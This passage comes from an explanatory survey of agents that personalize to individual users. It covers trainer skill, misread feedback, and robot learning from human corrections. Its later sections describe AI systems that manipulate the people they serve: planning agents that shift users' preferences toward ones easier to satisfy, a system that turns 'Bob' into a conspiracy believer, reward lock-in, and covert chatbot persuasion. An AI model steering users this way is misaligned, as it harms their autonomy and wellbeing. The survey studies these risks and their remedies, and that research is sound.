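where vₖ depends on how long someone has been using the app. Its values at nearby times are correlated, so recent data count for more. In a simulation where users gradually tired of suggestions and began to respond badly in the seventh week, a good agent should have learned to send fewer. By week ten, this one was sending suggestions to the first group of users at 30% of decision times and to the last group at only 6%. Separate learning was still sending them at 76% and 59%.

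The later users benefited because the agent had already seen earlier ones lose interest. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge that the early users were worse off because the agent was still learning this from them. The shared term has the same value for everyone at the same stage, so the agent can use it to learn that people generally tire of an app after six weeks, but not that one person has just injured a knee.

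### When a varied population speeds up learning

Differences between people can also help an agent by revealing features of its options that a uniform population would never respond to. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies this for chatbots that have to learn both the shared features φ and the personal weights λ that their reward models combine. Cai and colleagues use the same reward structure.

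Suppose φ has two features, detail and warmth, and three users have weights of (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0.5, 0). They differ in how much they care about detail, but none of them cares about warmth, so their choices cannot teach the chatbot which answers are warm. Adding a user with weights (0, 1) fills the gap. Formally, the average of λλᵀ over the users has to be an invertible matrix. For the original three users it is

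[1.75 0; 0 0]

which has no inverse, and with the fourth it becomes

[1.31 0; 0 0.25]

which does. A model with ten features needs at least ten users with suitably different weights to meet this condition.

Kang requires only that users cover the features that could change which answer is best for someone. Kang proves that if they do, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the chatbot runs, even without deliberate exploration. Otherwise, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions for every learner in a broad class. User diversity would then be both sufficient and necessary for fast personalized learning.

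The theorem has strong assumptions. A fixed group of users keeps coming back, their preferences never change, and their choices follow the noisy-choice model. The chatbot's family of reward models must be closed and bounded, vary continuously, and contain the true one. For practically every user and prompt, one answer must be better than all others by at least a fixed margin. Regret is also calculated for the answer that the learned model ranks first, although the chatbot samples the answers it shows users and may show worse ones.

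The required margin may make the diversity condition redundant. If two reward models give nearly the same score to every answer, and the best answer in each leads by a clear margin, both must rank the same answer first. Kang's proof that slow learning is unavoidable relies on two models whose scores nearly match but whose best answers differ, which the other assumptions seem to rule out. Kang's theorem for learning from a fixed dataset also establishes a fast rate from these assumptions, without a diversity condition. So the result is better evidence that learning is fast when every user has a clear favourite than that diversity is necessary.

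Real users often lack a clear favourite. In the repeated comparisons described earlier, people chose the same chatbot answer only 68% of the time. Drift would also break the guarantee. In the thermostat example, the error for a changeable occupant never falls below 0.64, so losses keep accumulating at a steady rate.

Kang's experiments used only simulated users. In the main one, ten users with varied preferences made about 40,000 choices each, and regret levelled off well before the end. All three runs used the same varied population, so they show that learning can be fast with diverse users but don't test what happens when users are alike. Real people supply far less data. Participants in PRISM, for example, had about six conversations each.

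An agent may still adapt quickly when a preference is simple and consistent. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a language model learned preferences that the researchers had specified. Its win rate rose from parity to over 85% after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. When the researchers introduced three compatible preferences one after another, the model learned the later ones without losing the earlier ones.

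### Some people train agents better than others

People also differ in how well they teach, which affects how fast an agent learns from them. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 adults new to the method trained agents to play three computer games: bowling, finding treasure in a maze, and hide-and-seek. Participants rated the agent's performance continuously by moving a mouse pointer. After ten minutes, a model that had learned to imitate their feedback took over for another ten.

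Before the training, participants took six short tests, covering reaction time, judging alignment by eye, predicting a ball's motion, rotating shapes mentally, fitting shapes together and recognizing a maze from a video. People who ranked higher on these tests tended to train better agents (p = 0.001), and agents trained by the 15 highest scorers did better than the average for all 50 participants. The two shape tests were the strongest predictors overall, and people with faster reactions tended to get better results in hide-and-seek.

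*CREW* (2024), which introduced the software used in these experiments, reports a similar pattern for an older training method, so the pattern is not specific to one algorithm. Among 50 participants, those who were better at predicting movement and at the shape tests trained better agents for the treasure game. But other differences, such as experience with video games, could explain both the test scores and the training results. Six tests and three games give 18 possible correlations, and about one would look significant by chance. The overall relationship is therefore more convincing than the results for individual tests.

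On average, agents trained with feedback from untrained participants did much better in the two harder games than agents that learned from the game score alone. More participants also reached a given level of performance with the new method than with the older one, so a better algorithm can make up for some of the differences between trainers.

The thermostat formula suggests one reason a trainer's skill matters. Suppose one trainer's feedback has twice the standard deviation of another's, and the target drifts slowly (q = 0.01). The best step size is about 0.05 for the noisier trainer and 0.095 for the other, so with the noisier trainer the agent takes about twice as long to correct a bad initial estimate and ends up with about twice the squared error. An agent that used the same step size for both would learn too slowly from the better trainer or react too strongly to the noisier trainer's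 mistakes.

Part of the apparent difference in skill may also come from the software. To allow for reaction time, the researchers assumed that everyone's feedback referred to what the agent had done two seconds earlier in bowling and one second earlier in the other games. They chose these delays by trying the system themselves. If a participant took two seconds to react in hide-and-seek, the software would have matched their feedback to the wrong moment throughout the game. This could explain some of the link between reaction time and performance, and measuring each trainer's delay beforehand might weaken that link.

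## What happens when the agent misreads the person

An agent that misjudges a trainer's reaction time mostly just learns more slowly. But if it misunderstands more deeply how the person behaves, it can learn the wrong goal and become more confident in it with each new observation. A personal model depends on one person's behaviour, so an error about that behaviour can make the model worse than having none.

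### Late, missing and tired feedback

An agent can link late feedback to the wrong action, as in the collision-warning example. If a trainer presses a "bad" button just after a robot arm has begun to pull back from a cup of hot tea, the robot may learn not to pull back.

Missing feedback is harder to correct for, because trainers mean different things by it. Silence signals criticism from a trainer who praises correct actions and ignores the rest, but approval from one who speaks up only when something goes wrong. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng et al., 2015) showed that users give feedback in many different ways, whereas earlier methods had assumed that everyone gives it the same way.

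A trainer who praises 80% of correct actions and punishes 10% of wrong ones stays silent after 20% of the correct actions and 90% of the wrong ones. If an action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, silence means an 82% chance that it was wrong. An agent that assumed the trainer praised 10% of correct actions and punished 80% of wrong ones would put the chance at 18%. A feeding robot that made this mistake could keep moving the spoon too fast, because the trainer usually says nothing when the speed is wrong and the robot would take the silence as approval.

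An agent can infer the trainer's strategy along with the task. If an untrained robot gets plenty of praise and no punishment in its first hour, when most of its actions must be wrong, its trainer is probably staying silent to signal mistakes. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin et al., 2014) tested two algorithms that account for the trainer's strategy. With real trainers, both learned a contextual bandit task faster than algorithms that treat feedback as a number. Results were similar with simulated trainers, including in tasks with several steps.

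Designers can also tell trainers what their silence will mean. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment by Cederborg and colleagues in which some trainers were told that silence counted as praise and others that it counted as criticism. To perform well, the agent had to interpret silence the way its trainer had been told it would. Some methods instead assume that silence means the same thing for everyone. The theoretical analysis in *RLIF* (2023) gives a robot one point for every step at which nobody intervenes. That works with a watchful operator, but it rewards the robot for any mistake that a distracted operator misses.

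An agent can mistake tiredness for a change in preference. Suppose an exoskeleton wearer, when fresh, rates a strong push 7 out of 10 and a weak one 5, and rates everything 3 points lower by evening. If the device tries the weak push in the morning and the strong one in the evening, it records 5 and 4 and switches back to the weak push, which the wearer likes less. Trying both settings in each session would avoid the error but require twice as many trials. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argues that models of people should be personal, contextual and dynamic, because energy and motivation change during an interaction. It is a position paper and doesn't measure the size of these effects. Trainers may also praise an agent less as it improves, which MacGlashan and colleagues recommend to reduce the trainer's workload, so a decline in praise alone is weak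 evidence that the trainer wants something different.

### A limitation that looks like a preference

Suppose a care robot shops for someone who eats biscuits for lunch every day. There is soup in the cupboard, but heating it means standing at the stove for ten minutes, and this person has a bad back. The robot starts by treating "prefers soup" and "prefers biscuits" as equally likely. It assigns the preferred food a value of 3 and the other a value of 1, and uses the noisy-choice model with β = 1. Under that model, someone who prefers biscuits picks them 88% of the time, and someone who prefers soup picks them 12% of the time. Each biscuit lunch therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "prefers biscuits" by e², or about 7.4. The robot is 88% sure after one lunch and 99.8% sure after three, and it stops buying soup.

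In fact the lunches carry no information, because this person would have eaten the biscuits either way. We can measure the resulting error with *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the robot gave to the truth, so lower is better. If half of the people in this situation prefer soup, a robot that ignored the lunches would score 0.69. One that learned from them would average 1.13 after the first lunch and 3.00 after the third. The average gets worse with more lunches because the robot becomes slightly more accurate about the people who prefer biscuits and much less accurate about those who prefer soup.

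Testing the model on new lunches wouldn't reveal the error, because the model would predict biscuits and the person would eat biscuits. Personal reward models are usually tested on how accurately they predict choices, which can't show whether a choice reflects a preference or a constraint that never changes.

The same problem affects a proposal by Jeon and colleagues that robots could also learn from the type of feedback a person chooses. If someone switches a robot off instead of nudging its arm, stopping was presumably the more fitting response. But the person may not know that the arm can be nudged, or may not be strong enough to nudge it.

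*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports a limitation of this kind in real people. Ten participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the agent had to infer where the pad was. Players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An agent that assumed they were skilled could conclude that they had been aiming for a spot nearer the middle. People new to a robot arm's controls can mislead the robot about their goal in the same way.

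Exploration can turn a misreading into a physical danger. Suppose illness has dulled an occupant's sense of cold, so they never complain about a chilly bedroom. The thermostat described earlier earns reward when the occupant wants no change and loses some for using energy, so it would learn to keep the room cold. It could also do harm before learning anything. Say it decides every half hour and acts at random 10% of the time, and the two coldest of its eleven actions are dangerous for this occupant. It would then choose one of them at random about six times a week. A shared policy learned from healthy occupants might be no safer, since cold nights would appear harmless in their data. To protect this occupant, the thermostat needs a fixed minimum temperature or information from outside the loop, such as a doctor's instruction.

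### How wrong a model of the person can be

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured the effect of such errors using simulated people, because researchers can't choose a real person's biases and don't know the person's true rewards. Each bias was created by changing one part of the standard calculation of future reward. Some simulated people overestimated their control over random events, some were too optimistic, and some ignored everything more than a few steps ahead. When the robot assumed these people made only random mistakes, its inferences could be worse than its starting beliefs. In many cases it did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it was wrong about the bias's strength.

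A known bias can even make it easier to infer what a person likes. If someone always heats the soup because they like it best, we can't tell whether they like biscuits at all. But if we know they eat anything they like that is within reach, we can tell by whether they take the biscuits when they have the chance.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated merging task, where the robot had to infer which of four reward settings a driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the setting, so the robot's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 from guessing among four equally likely settings. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and otherwise merged. This difference lowered the log loss to 0.690, about the same as narrowing the four settings down to two. The robot benefits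 only if it models the bias accurately, and it should use the short-sighted driver's behaviour to infer their reward setting without imitating that behaviour.

Treating a short-sighted person as a careful planner is a large error. Every model of a person also contains small errors, and Hong and colleagues asked how much those matter. Their first theorem is discouraging. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as you like, yet for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. (Its squared error is more than half the largest possible.)

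In the proof, this person has a quirk at exactly the recorded actions. Suppose an occupant once set a dial to 21.37 degrees. If people who like cool rooms were unusually likely to choose 21.37, but not 21.36 or 21.38, the setting would be strong evidence that the occupant likes cool rooms. A model without the quirk would miss that evidence, even though it predicts the person's behaviour almost perfectly. Real people are unlikely to have quirks that coincide with the recorded actions.

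The second theorem excludes such quirks and gives a limit on the error:

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(π* ‖ π̃) ]

Here θ* stands for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones. The KL term measures how far the person's real action probabilities π* are from the model's probabilities π̃, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant c describes how sharply behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. If the KL term halves, so does the limit on the squared reward error.

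The theorem requires that behaviour respond to rewards in a regular way. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, and they warn that relying on the limit in such cases could lead to catastrophic errors without anyone noticing. The person with the biscuits also violates it, because their lunches don't depend on their preferences at all, so no positive c exists and the theorem doesn't apply.

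Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be very loose. Hong and colleagues also give an upper bound on the model error when a person undervalues the future. Suppose there are four actions and rewards of at most 1, and the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the person's is 0.5. The bound on the KL term is then 64, whereas a model that assumed the person acted at random would have a KL term of at most 1.4. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence that improving a model helps than it is that any particular model is good enough.

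For a test with human data, Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the ten Lunar Lander players and treated it as the true human. They then moved the agent's model in steps from skilled play towards that policy, and the reward error fell as the model got closer. But the final model was the same policy that had produced the demonstrations, and it blended all ten players, so the test can't show how accurately anyone could model a single player.

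### What robots learn from imperfect rescues

Robots that learn from human takeovers depend on a simple model of the person, in which the operator's corrections are good. Work on real robots in 2025 and 2026 shows that much can go wrong when they aren't.

*ROVE* (2026) used human corrections to train a humanoid robot to wipe a whiteboard and put bread in a toaster. Before taking over, an operator in a motion-capture suit and headset has to match the robot's posture, and even skilled operators then hesitate or pull their hands back. HG-DAgger, which imitates every correction, did worse on both tasks than the robot's starting policy, and the robot often moved hesitantly. ROVE separates this adjustment period from the recovery that follows. It then estimates how well the better recoveries from each situation turn out, and trains the robot to favour actions that work better than its usual ones.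 Over three rounds of training, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task. Some of the gain came from the new data collected in each round.

The timing of the penalty also seemed to matter. The method marks a takeover as a failure by applying a penalty when the operator has finished adjusting. In a variant that applied it at the start of the takeover, success on the whiteboard fell from 65% to 50%. With 20 trials per setting, that is a difference of three trials and could be chance.

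Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, let the robot decide situation by situation how closely to imitate the operator. Their method, SiLRI, estimates the average human action in a situation and its standard deviation σ. It then requires

distance between the robot's action and the average human action ≤ κ · σ

where κ is a constant. In 20 demonstrations of hanging up a decorative knot, people picked up the knot in much the same way each time but varied more when the task needed precision. The robot therefore copies them closely at the start and relies more on its own trial and error later. It reached 90% success in half the time or less that HIL-SERL needed, a leading method that mixes people's corrections into ordinary reinforcement learning.

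But if an operator makes the same mistake every time, σ is small and SiLRI copies the mistake closely. The method protects against noisy operators but not against biased ones, and biased behaviour misled the robots in the simulations by Chan and colleagues.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat a takeover as a comparison. The operator's action was better than the one the robot was about to take, but it need not have been the best. Training pulls the robot towards the first action and away from the second, and the pull weakens once the robot's own action looks at least as good. The team compared several methods on a real arm, with no human help during the final test:

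| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (imitates corrections) | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL (mixes corrections into ordinary learning) | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SiLRI (imitates where people are consistent) | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL (treats corrections as comparisons) | 100% | 70% | 68% |

SiLRI and OHP-RL nearly tied on the sandbag task when operators guided the arm back towards the right path. When operators only moved it out of danger, SiLRI's success rate fell to 30% and OHP-RL's to 52%. Moving the arm to safety doesn't demonstrate the task, so a robot that imitates the movement learns to retreat. OHP-RL also needed the reward for completing the task. With comparisons alone, it pressed the bell only 34% of the time.

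Successful rescues cause a different error, because ordinary value learning gives credit to the mistake that made the rescue necessary. With a discount factor of 0.99, a mistake made 30 steps before the end of a successful attempt gets 74% of the credit for that success. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trained a model on 20 demonstrations per task to estimate task progress. When estimated progress drops before a takeover, their method marks the actions that probably caused it. If the robot still values its own rejected action at 0.8 and the operator's at 0.6, the method subtracts up to 0.2 from the values it is learning for those earlier actions. Across five tasks on a real arm, average success rose from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5%. On assembly, the hardest task, it rose from 10% to 62.5%.

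Operators can also step in before the robot makes a mistake. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, gave operators a headset that displays the robot's planned movement in the room. Late corrections contain a lot of backing up, and robots trained on them backed up even when nothing was wrong. Early corrections reduced this about tenfold. The method also learns by comparing the rejected plan with the operator's correction. Its average success rate was 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger trained on late corrections. With a newer robot model, the rates were 76.9% and 57.8%.

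Most of the improvement in success seems to need both early corrections and learning by comparison instead of imitation. With early corrections, comparison did better than imitation on three of four tasks and tied on the fourth. But early corrections gave imitation no consistent advantage over late ones. With a mix of early and late corrections, the comparison method's success rate fell to between 0% and 20%, while imitation did better than with either kind alone. Real operators differ in how soon they step in, so a team could easily produce such a mix.

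Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that results depended heavily on operators' habits when collecting data. Their operators watched the robot for a while, then demonstrated the situations in which it often failed. This and other kinds of human help made learning about 50% more efficient, but the benefit depends partly on how well the operator chooses what to demonstrate.

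### What it costs to guard against misreading

One defence is to consider several models of the person at once. Suppose the care robot gives a 20% chance to the possibility that the person eats whatever is within reach. After three lunches of biscuits, it still gives "prefers soup" a probability of 21%, instead of the less than 1% it would give without that possibility. After 20 lunches, it gives 43%. Someone who chose freely and preferred biscuits would probably have had soup two or three times by then, so the unbroken run is evidence that something other than taste is involved.

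This caution makes the robot slower to learn about people who do choose freely. After one lunch, it assigns a probability of 75% to a preference for biscuits, instead of 88%. The designers also have to think of the alternative explanation in advance, because the robot can't assign probability to a constraint they didn't include.

Asking is often better. If the robot heats the soup and offers both foods, someone who prefers soup will take it 88% of the time under the same model. The robot learns more from that one lunch than from any number of lunches with only biscuits in reach. Questions take people's time, though, and people may answer carelessly or without having a real preference. Lindner and El-Assady suggest choosing the type of feedback to suit the user. With a suitable interface, a novice who can't demonstrate a task well may still be able to judge someone else's attempt.

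Supervising robots also takes a lot of human time. Even with Liu and colleagues' method, people controlled the arm for 32% of its steps during training. *UniIntervene* (2026) tries to reduce this work by training the robot to detect when it is stuck and to recover by aiming for situations that past takeovers reached. People then handle only the cases it can't resolve. The approach assumes that the main problem in training is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure, which may be true of a robot arm on a workbench but not of a device attached to a person.

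The agent can also fall back on a shared policy when it is uncertain about its personal model. Suppose a standard menu suits 60% of a care home's residents, while personal menus suit 95% of the residents the robot reads correctly and 30% of those it misreads. Personal menus are better on average if the robot reads more than about 46% of residents correctly. But a misread resident's chance of getting a suitable menu falls from 60% to 30%, so a wrong personal model can leave that resident worse off than having none, even when personalization helps overall.

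Falling back for every resident whose behaviour looks odd would protect some of them, but it would also withhold personal menus from residents with unusual needs, who benefit most from them. Falling back also can't correct an error that most people share. The Lunar Lander players generally misjudged gravity, so an agent that pooled their flights and assumed they were skilled would infer the wrong location for the landing pad for all of them.

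## Whether the agent serves preferences or changes them

An agent can also learn a person's preferences correctly and then change them. To adapt to someone whose preferences change from day to day, it has to learn how they change, and its own actions are one cause of those changes. If some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, an agent that plans ahead can get more reward by steering the person towards the easier ones, even if its designers never intended this.

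People whose preferences change pose a problem for an agent even before it influences them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant can't obey both requests. If it were trained to maximize her future satisfaction, it might avoid the conflict by soothing her worries about her health until she no longer minded what she ate.

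### A decision process in which the person can change

The model that Carroll and colleagues propose, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, adds the person's *cognitive state* θ to the usual state s of the outside world. The cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person rates the agent's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. After an action a, both states change together, with probability

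T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). The agent's action helps determine the next θ, whereas in an assistance game θ is fixed and the agent only has to learn it.

The same person can score the same event differently in two cognitive states, so "maximize the reward" is incomplete until someone decides which state's scores to use. A policy is optimal for a cognitive state θ if no other policy does better when R_θ is applied to every step, including steps where the person is in a different state. The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal for every cognitive state the person could reach.

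If a designer treats the person's mood as one more sensor reading and runs Q-learning as before, the agent will normally score each step by the person's mood at that step. The designer has then adopted one answer to the question of whose scores should count without considering the others.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example is an invented user called Bob. At each step, an AI system either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at +10. As a believer, he scores being shown them at +100 and being left alone at −100. Each version of Bob would also judge the other's life by his own scores, so the process is normatively ambiguous, meaning it is unclear whose scores the system should follow.

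Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the agent adds up the scores he gives at each step. Influencing him subtracts 100 points at the first step and adds 100 at every later one.

| Steps the agent plans for | Always influence | Never influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influence is therefore the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps. If the agent discounts future rewards instead of stopping at a fixed horizon, influence is best when the discount factor γ exceeds 0.55, well below the 0.9 in the earlier thermostat example.

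One objection is that Bob's first score must be wrong, because someone who dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist would score it far below −100. To deter an agent that plans 100 steps ahead, he would have to score it below −8,900. Carroll and colleagues reply that if natural Bob may adjust his scores to get the outcome he wants, the believer may do the same, and each would keep adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's forever. They also point out that adding up the scores assumes a point from one version of Bob is worth the same as a point from the other.

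That assumption can produce a policy that every version of the person opposes. In another example, someone in their usual state gives the agent 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for intervening. Intervening puts them in a state in which they give 25 points for doing nothing and 20 for intervening. In both states, they want the agent to do nothing. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50 points, while intervening nine times and then stopping earns 185. The agent gains only because the altered person rates both actions higher, and real people also differ in how they use a rating scale.

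### Locking a person in

An obvious fix is to judge everything by the person's initial preferences. A developer does something close to this when they fit a personal reward model once and then train an agent against it over long conversations.

If Bob begins in his natural state, the agent now leaves him alone. But if he begins as a believer, the agent keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he then loses interest, it draws him back in, even though he now scores that at −100. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. A therapy chatbot could reinforce unhealthy patterns of thought that a user endorses in the first week but would otherwise have come to question. Refitting the model every few months may not help, because a user the agent has kept in the same state will express the same preferences again. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticizes personalized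 assistants for aiming at the preferences they currently infer without allowing for change in the user or in society.

Optimizing someone's first preferences can also change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An agent that optimized for his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would lose 10 points at each step by his own later scores.

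### Eight candidate objectives

The paper compares eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose scores count.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What it permits | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Any change that later scores repay | Changes that never pay off |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any change the person approves of afterwards | Outcomes the person ends up disliking |
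| Initial reward | The person at the start | Lock-in, and changes the first self wanted | Following a change of mind |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the agent | Influence that this hypothetical person would rate highly | Aiming at better preferences than they would have reached alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step | Help that leaves their development unchanged | All influence, including teaching |
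| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Influence that pays at once | Planning for any later benefit |
| Privileged reward | One version chosen by the designer | Whatever that version wants | Weight for any other version's wishes |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Influence that no version rates below inaction | Anything that leaves one version worse off |

Final reward gives the agent the most freedom to manipulate. Even when the agent plans only one step, converting Bob scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10. Converting him scores higher because Bob judges the result after he has become a believer. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons, since people judge an answer after it has affected them.

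Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD as a cautious alternative. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which requires a policy's expected score under R_θ to be at least as high as that of doing nothing, for every reachable θ. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the agent must choose one that no other can beat for one version of the person without scoring lower for another. Suppose a would-be chess player scores lessons at 2 and no lessons at 1, and after learning would score them at 8 and 0. Both versions prefer lessons, so the agent may teach. If the beginner were reluctant and scored lessons at 0, the agent could not teach, even though the later player would have been grateful for the lessons.

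A second invented user, Diana, illustrates the drawback of this caution. She is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she assigns −100 to being nudged and +10 to being left alone. Once energized, she assigns +100 to being nudged and −100 to being left alone. Bob's example uses the same numbers. Starting from Bob's natural state, only real-time reward, final reward or a badly chosen privileged reward would turn him into a believer. The other objectives protect Bob, but they also leave Diana on the couch.

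Many people would want the agent to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana. No formula based only on the scores and the transitions can do both, because the two problems are mathematically identical. This is the paper's best argument that no objective resolves the question, because it applies beyond the eight objectives the paper examines. A ninth might avoid their individual faults, but it would still have to treat Bob and Diana alike.

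The argument is about general-purpose objectives and is less of a problem for an agent with a narrow job. The reward for the HeartSteps walking app is the number of steps someone takes, not how much they like the app, so changing their opinion does not increase the reward unless they also walk more. In effect, its designers chose to favour the version of the user who wants to be active. That choice is easy to defend for people who joined a trial to become more active. Such a choice is much harder to defend for a chatbot or a social media feed, which can affect someone's politics, hobbies and friendships, because its designers would have to decide which changes to favour in each.

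### Why a shorter horizon helps only in part

Influencing Bob increases the agent's reward only from the third step, so a designer could try to prevent it by shortening the agent's planning horizon. The contextual bandits described earlier, which plan for one step, would not influence natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues find that the horizon has three conflicting effects.

A short horizon removes influence that takes many steps to carry out, because the agent never discovers it in training. It also removes influence that lowers reward at first and makes up the loss slowly. The paper also considers deterministic problems in which the person can change once and cannot change back. It proves that if the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best the agent could get without it, a real-time agent with a long enough horizon will always cause the change.

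But an agent with a short horizon also ignores any later loss of reward that its influence causes. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users distrust later recommendations, so a recommender that plans for one step will choose it and one that looks further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon could let the system discover slower strategies, such as encouraging habitual use. There also isn't always a single cut-off between safe and unsafe horizons. In one constructed example, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but suboptimal from two to five, optimal from six to fifteen, and suboptimal again from sixteen.

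It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimizing. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video separately but aimed to maximize watch time over the whole session. If a company repeatedly deploys such a system, records what users do and retrains it, the system should gradually learn which sequences of videos keep people watching, much as if it had planned them. A one-step horizon also doesn't help Bob once he believes, because showing him more of the same is then the best next step.

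### What a recommender does to simulated users

Two years before their work on Bob, some of the same researchers tried to measure and limit this kind of influence in recommender systems. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. Each user picked items according to the noisy-choice model, and their preferences gradually moved towards ones that the recommender seemed likely to satisfy. Users chose more consistently in some parts of the circle, which made them easier to please, so a recommender could gain by shifting their preferences there.

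The team compared a myopic recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to plan ahead. They scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time (engagement), by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if items were recommended at random, a proxy for how people would change "naturally". They then trained new recommenders to maximize the sum of all three scores, which penalizes shifting users away from their initial or "natural" preferences.

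| Score | Myopic | Planning ahead | Planning ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by about a third, but users would have found the chosen items worthless under their initial preferences. The penalty reversed this and reduced engagement by 30%. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, though less.

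A company can't observe its users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with a model of users learned only from records of what they had seen and chosen. The penalty still worked, and the learned model ranked the recommenders correctly. But it estimated the unpenalized recommender's total score at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, so a company relying on such a model could badly underestimate the harm.

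These results show that the incentive can arise and that a penalty can counter it, but not how often either happens. The researchers acknowledge that they built an environment that rewards manipulation, and they judged the penalized recommender by the same scores they had trained it on. A random feed is also a questionable standard for natural change, because it still influences people. In their 2024 paper, the researchers classify this method as a form of natural shifts reward, which gives up on improving people's preferences beyond where they would have gone naturally. They also say that nobody yet knows whether real recommenders that plan ahead discover harmful long-term strategies.

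### How far chatbots move real people

There is better evidence from real people about chatbots, although most of it concerns political opinions. The best field test so far is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

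Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

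Those survey experiments do find large effects. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems also raised nearly three times as much money for a charity as the canvassers did. The advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, since coached experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36–42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o, an older model, remained after a month.

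The two sets of results are compatible because a covert chatbot can rarely use its advantage. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power measured in studies has not appeared in the real world.

For agents that learn from individuals, though, the field experiment is only partly reassuring. The researchers told the chatbot what to argue and when, whereas an agent with an incentive to influence users would learn by trial and error what moves each one. Such an agent can also change tastes and habits without arguing, by choosing what people see. Because the experiment compared the covert chatbot with ordinary ones, it could not detect any influence that both have in common. There may be some, since *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found in a voice experiment with real participants that conversations shifted opinions even when the chatbot had no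 instructions to persuade.

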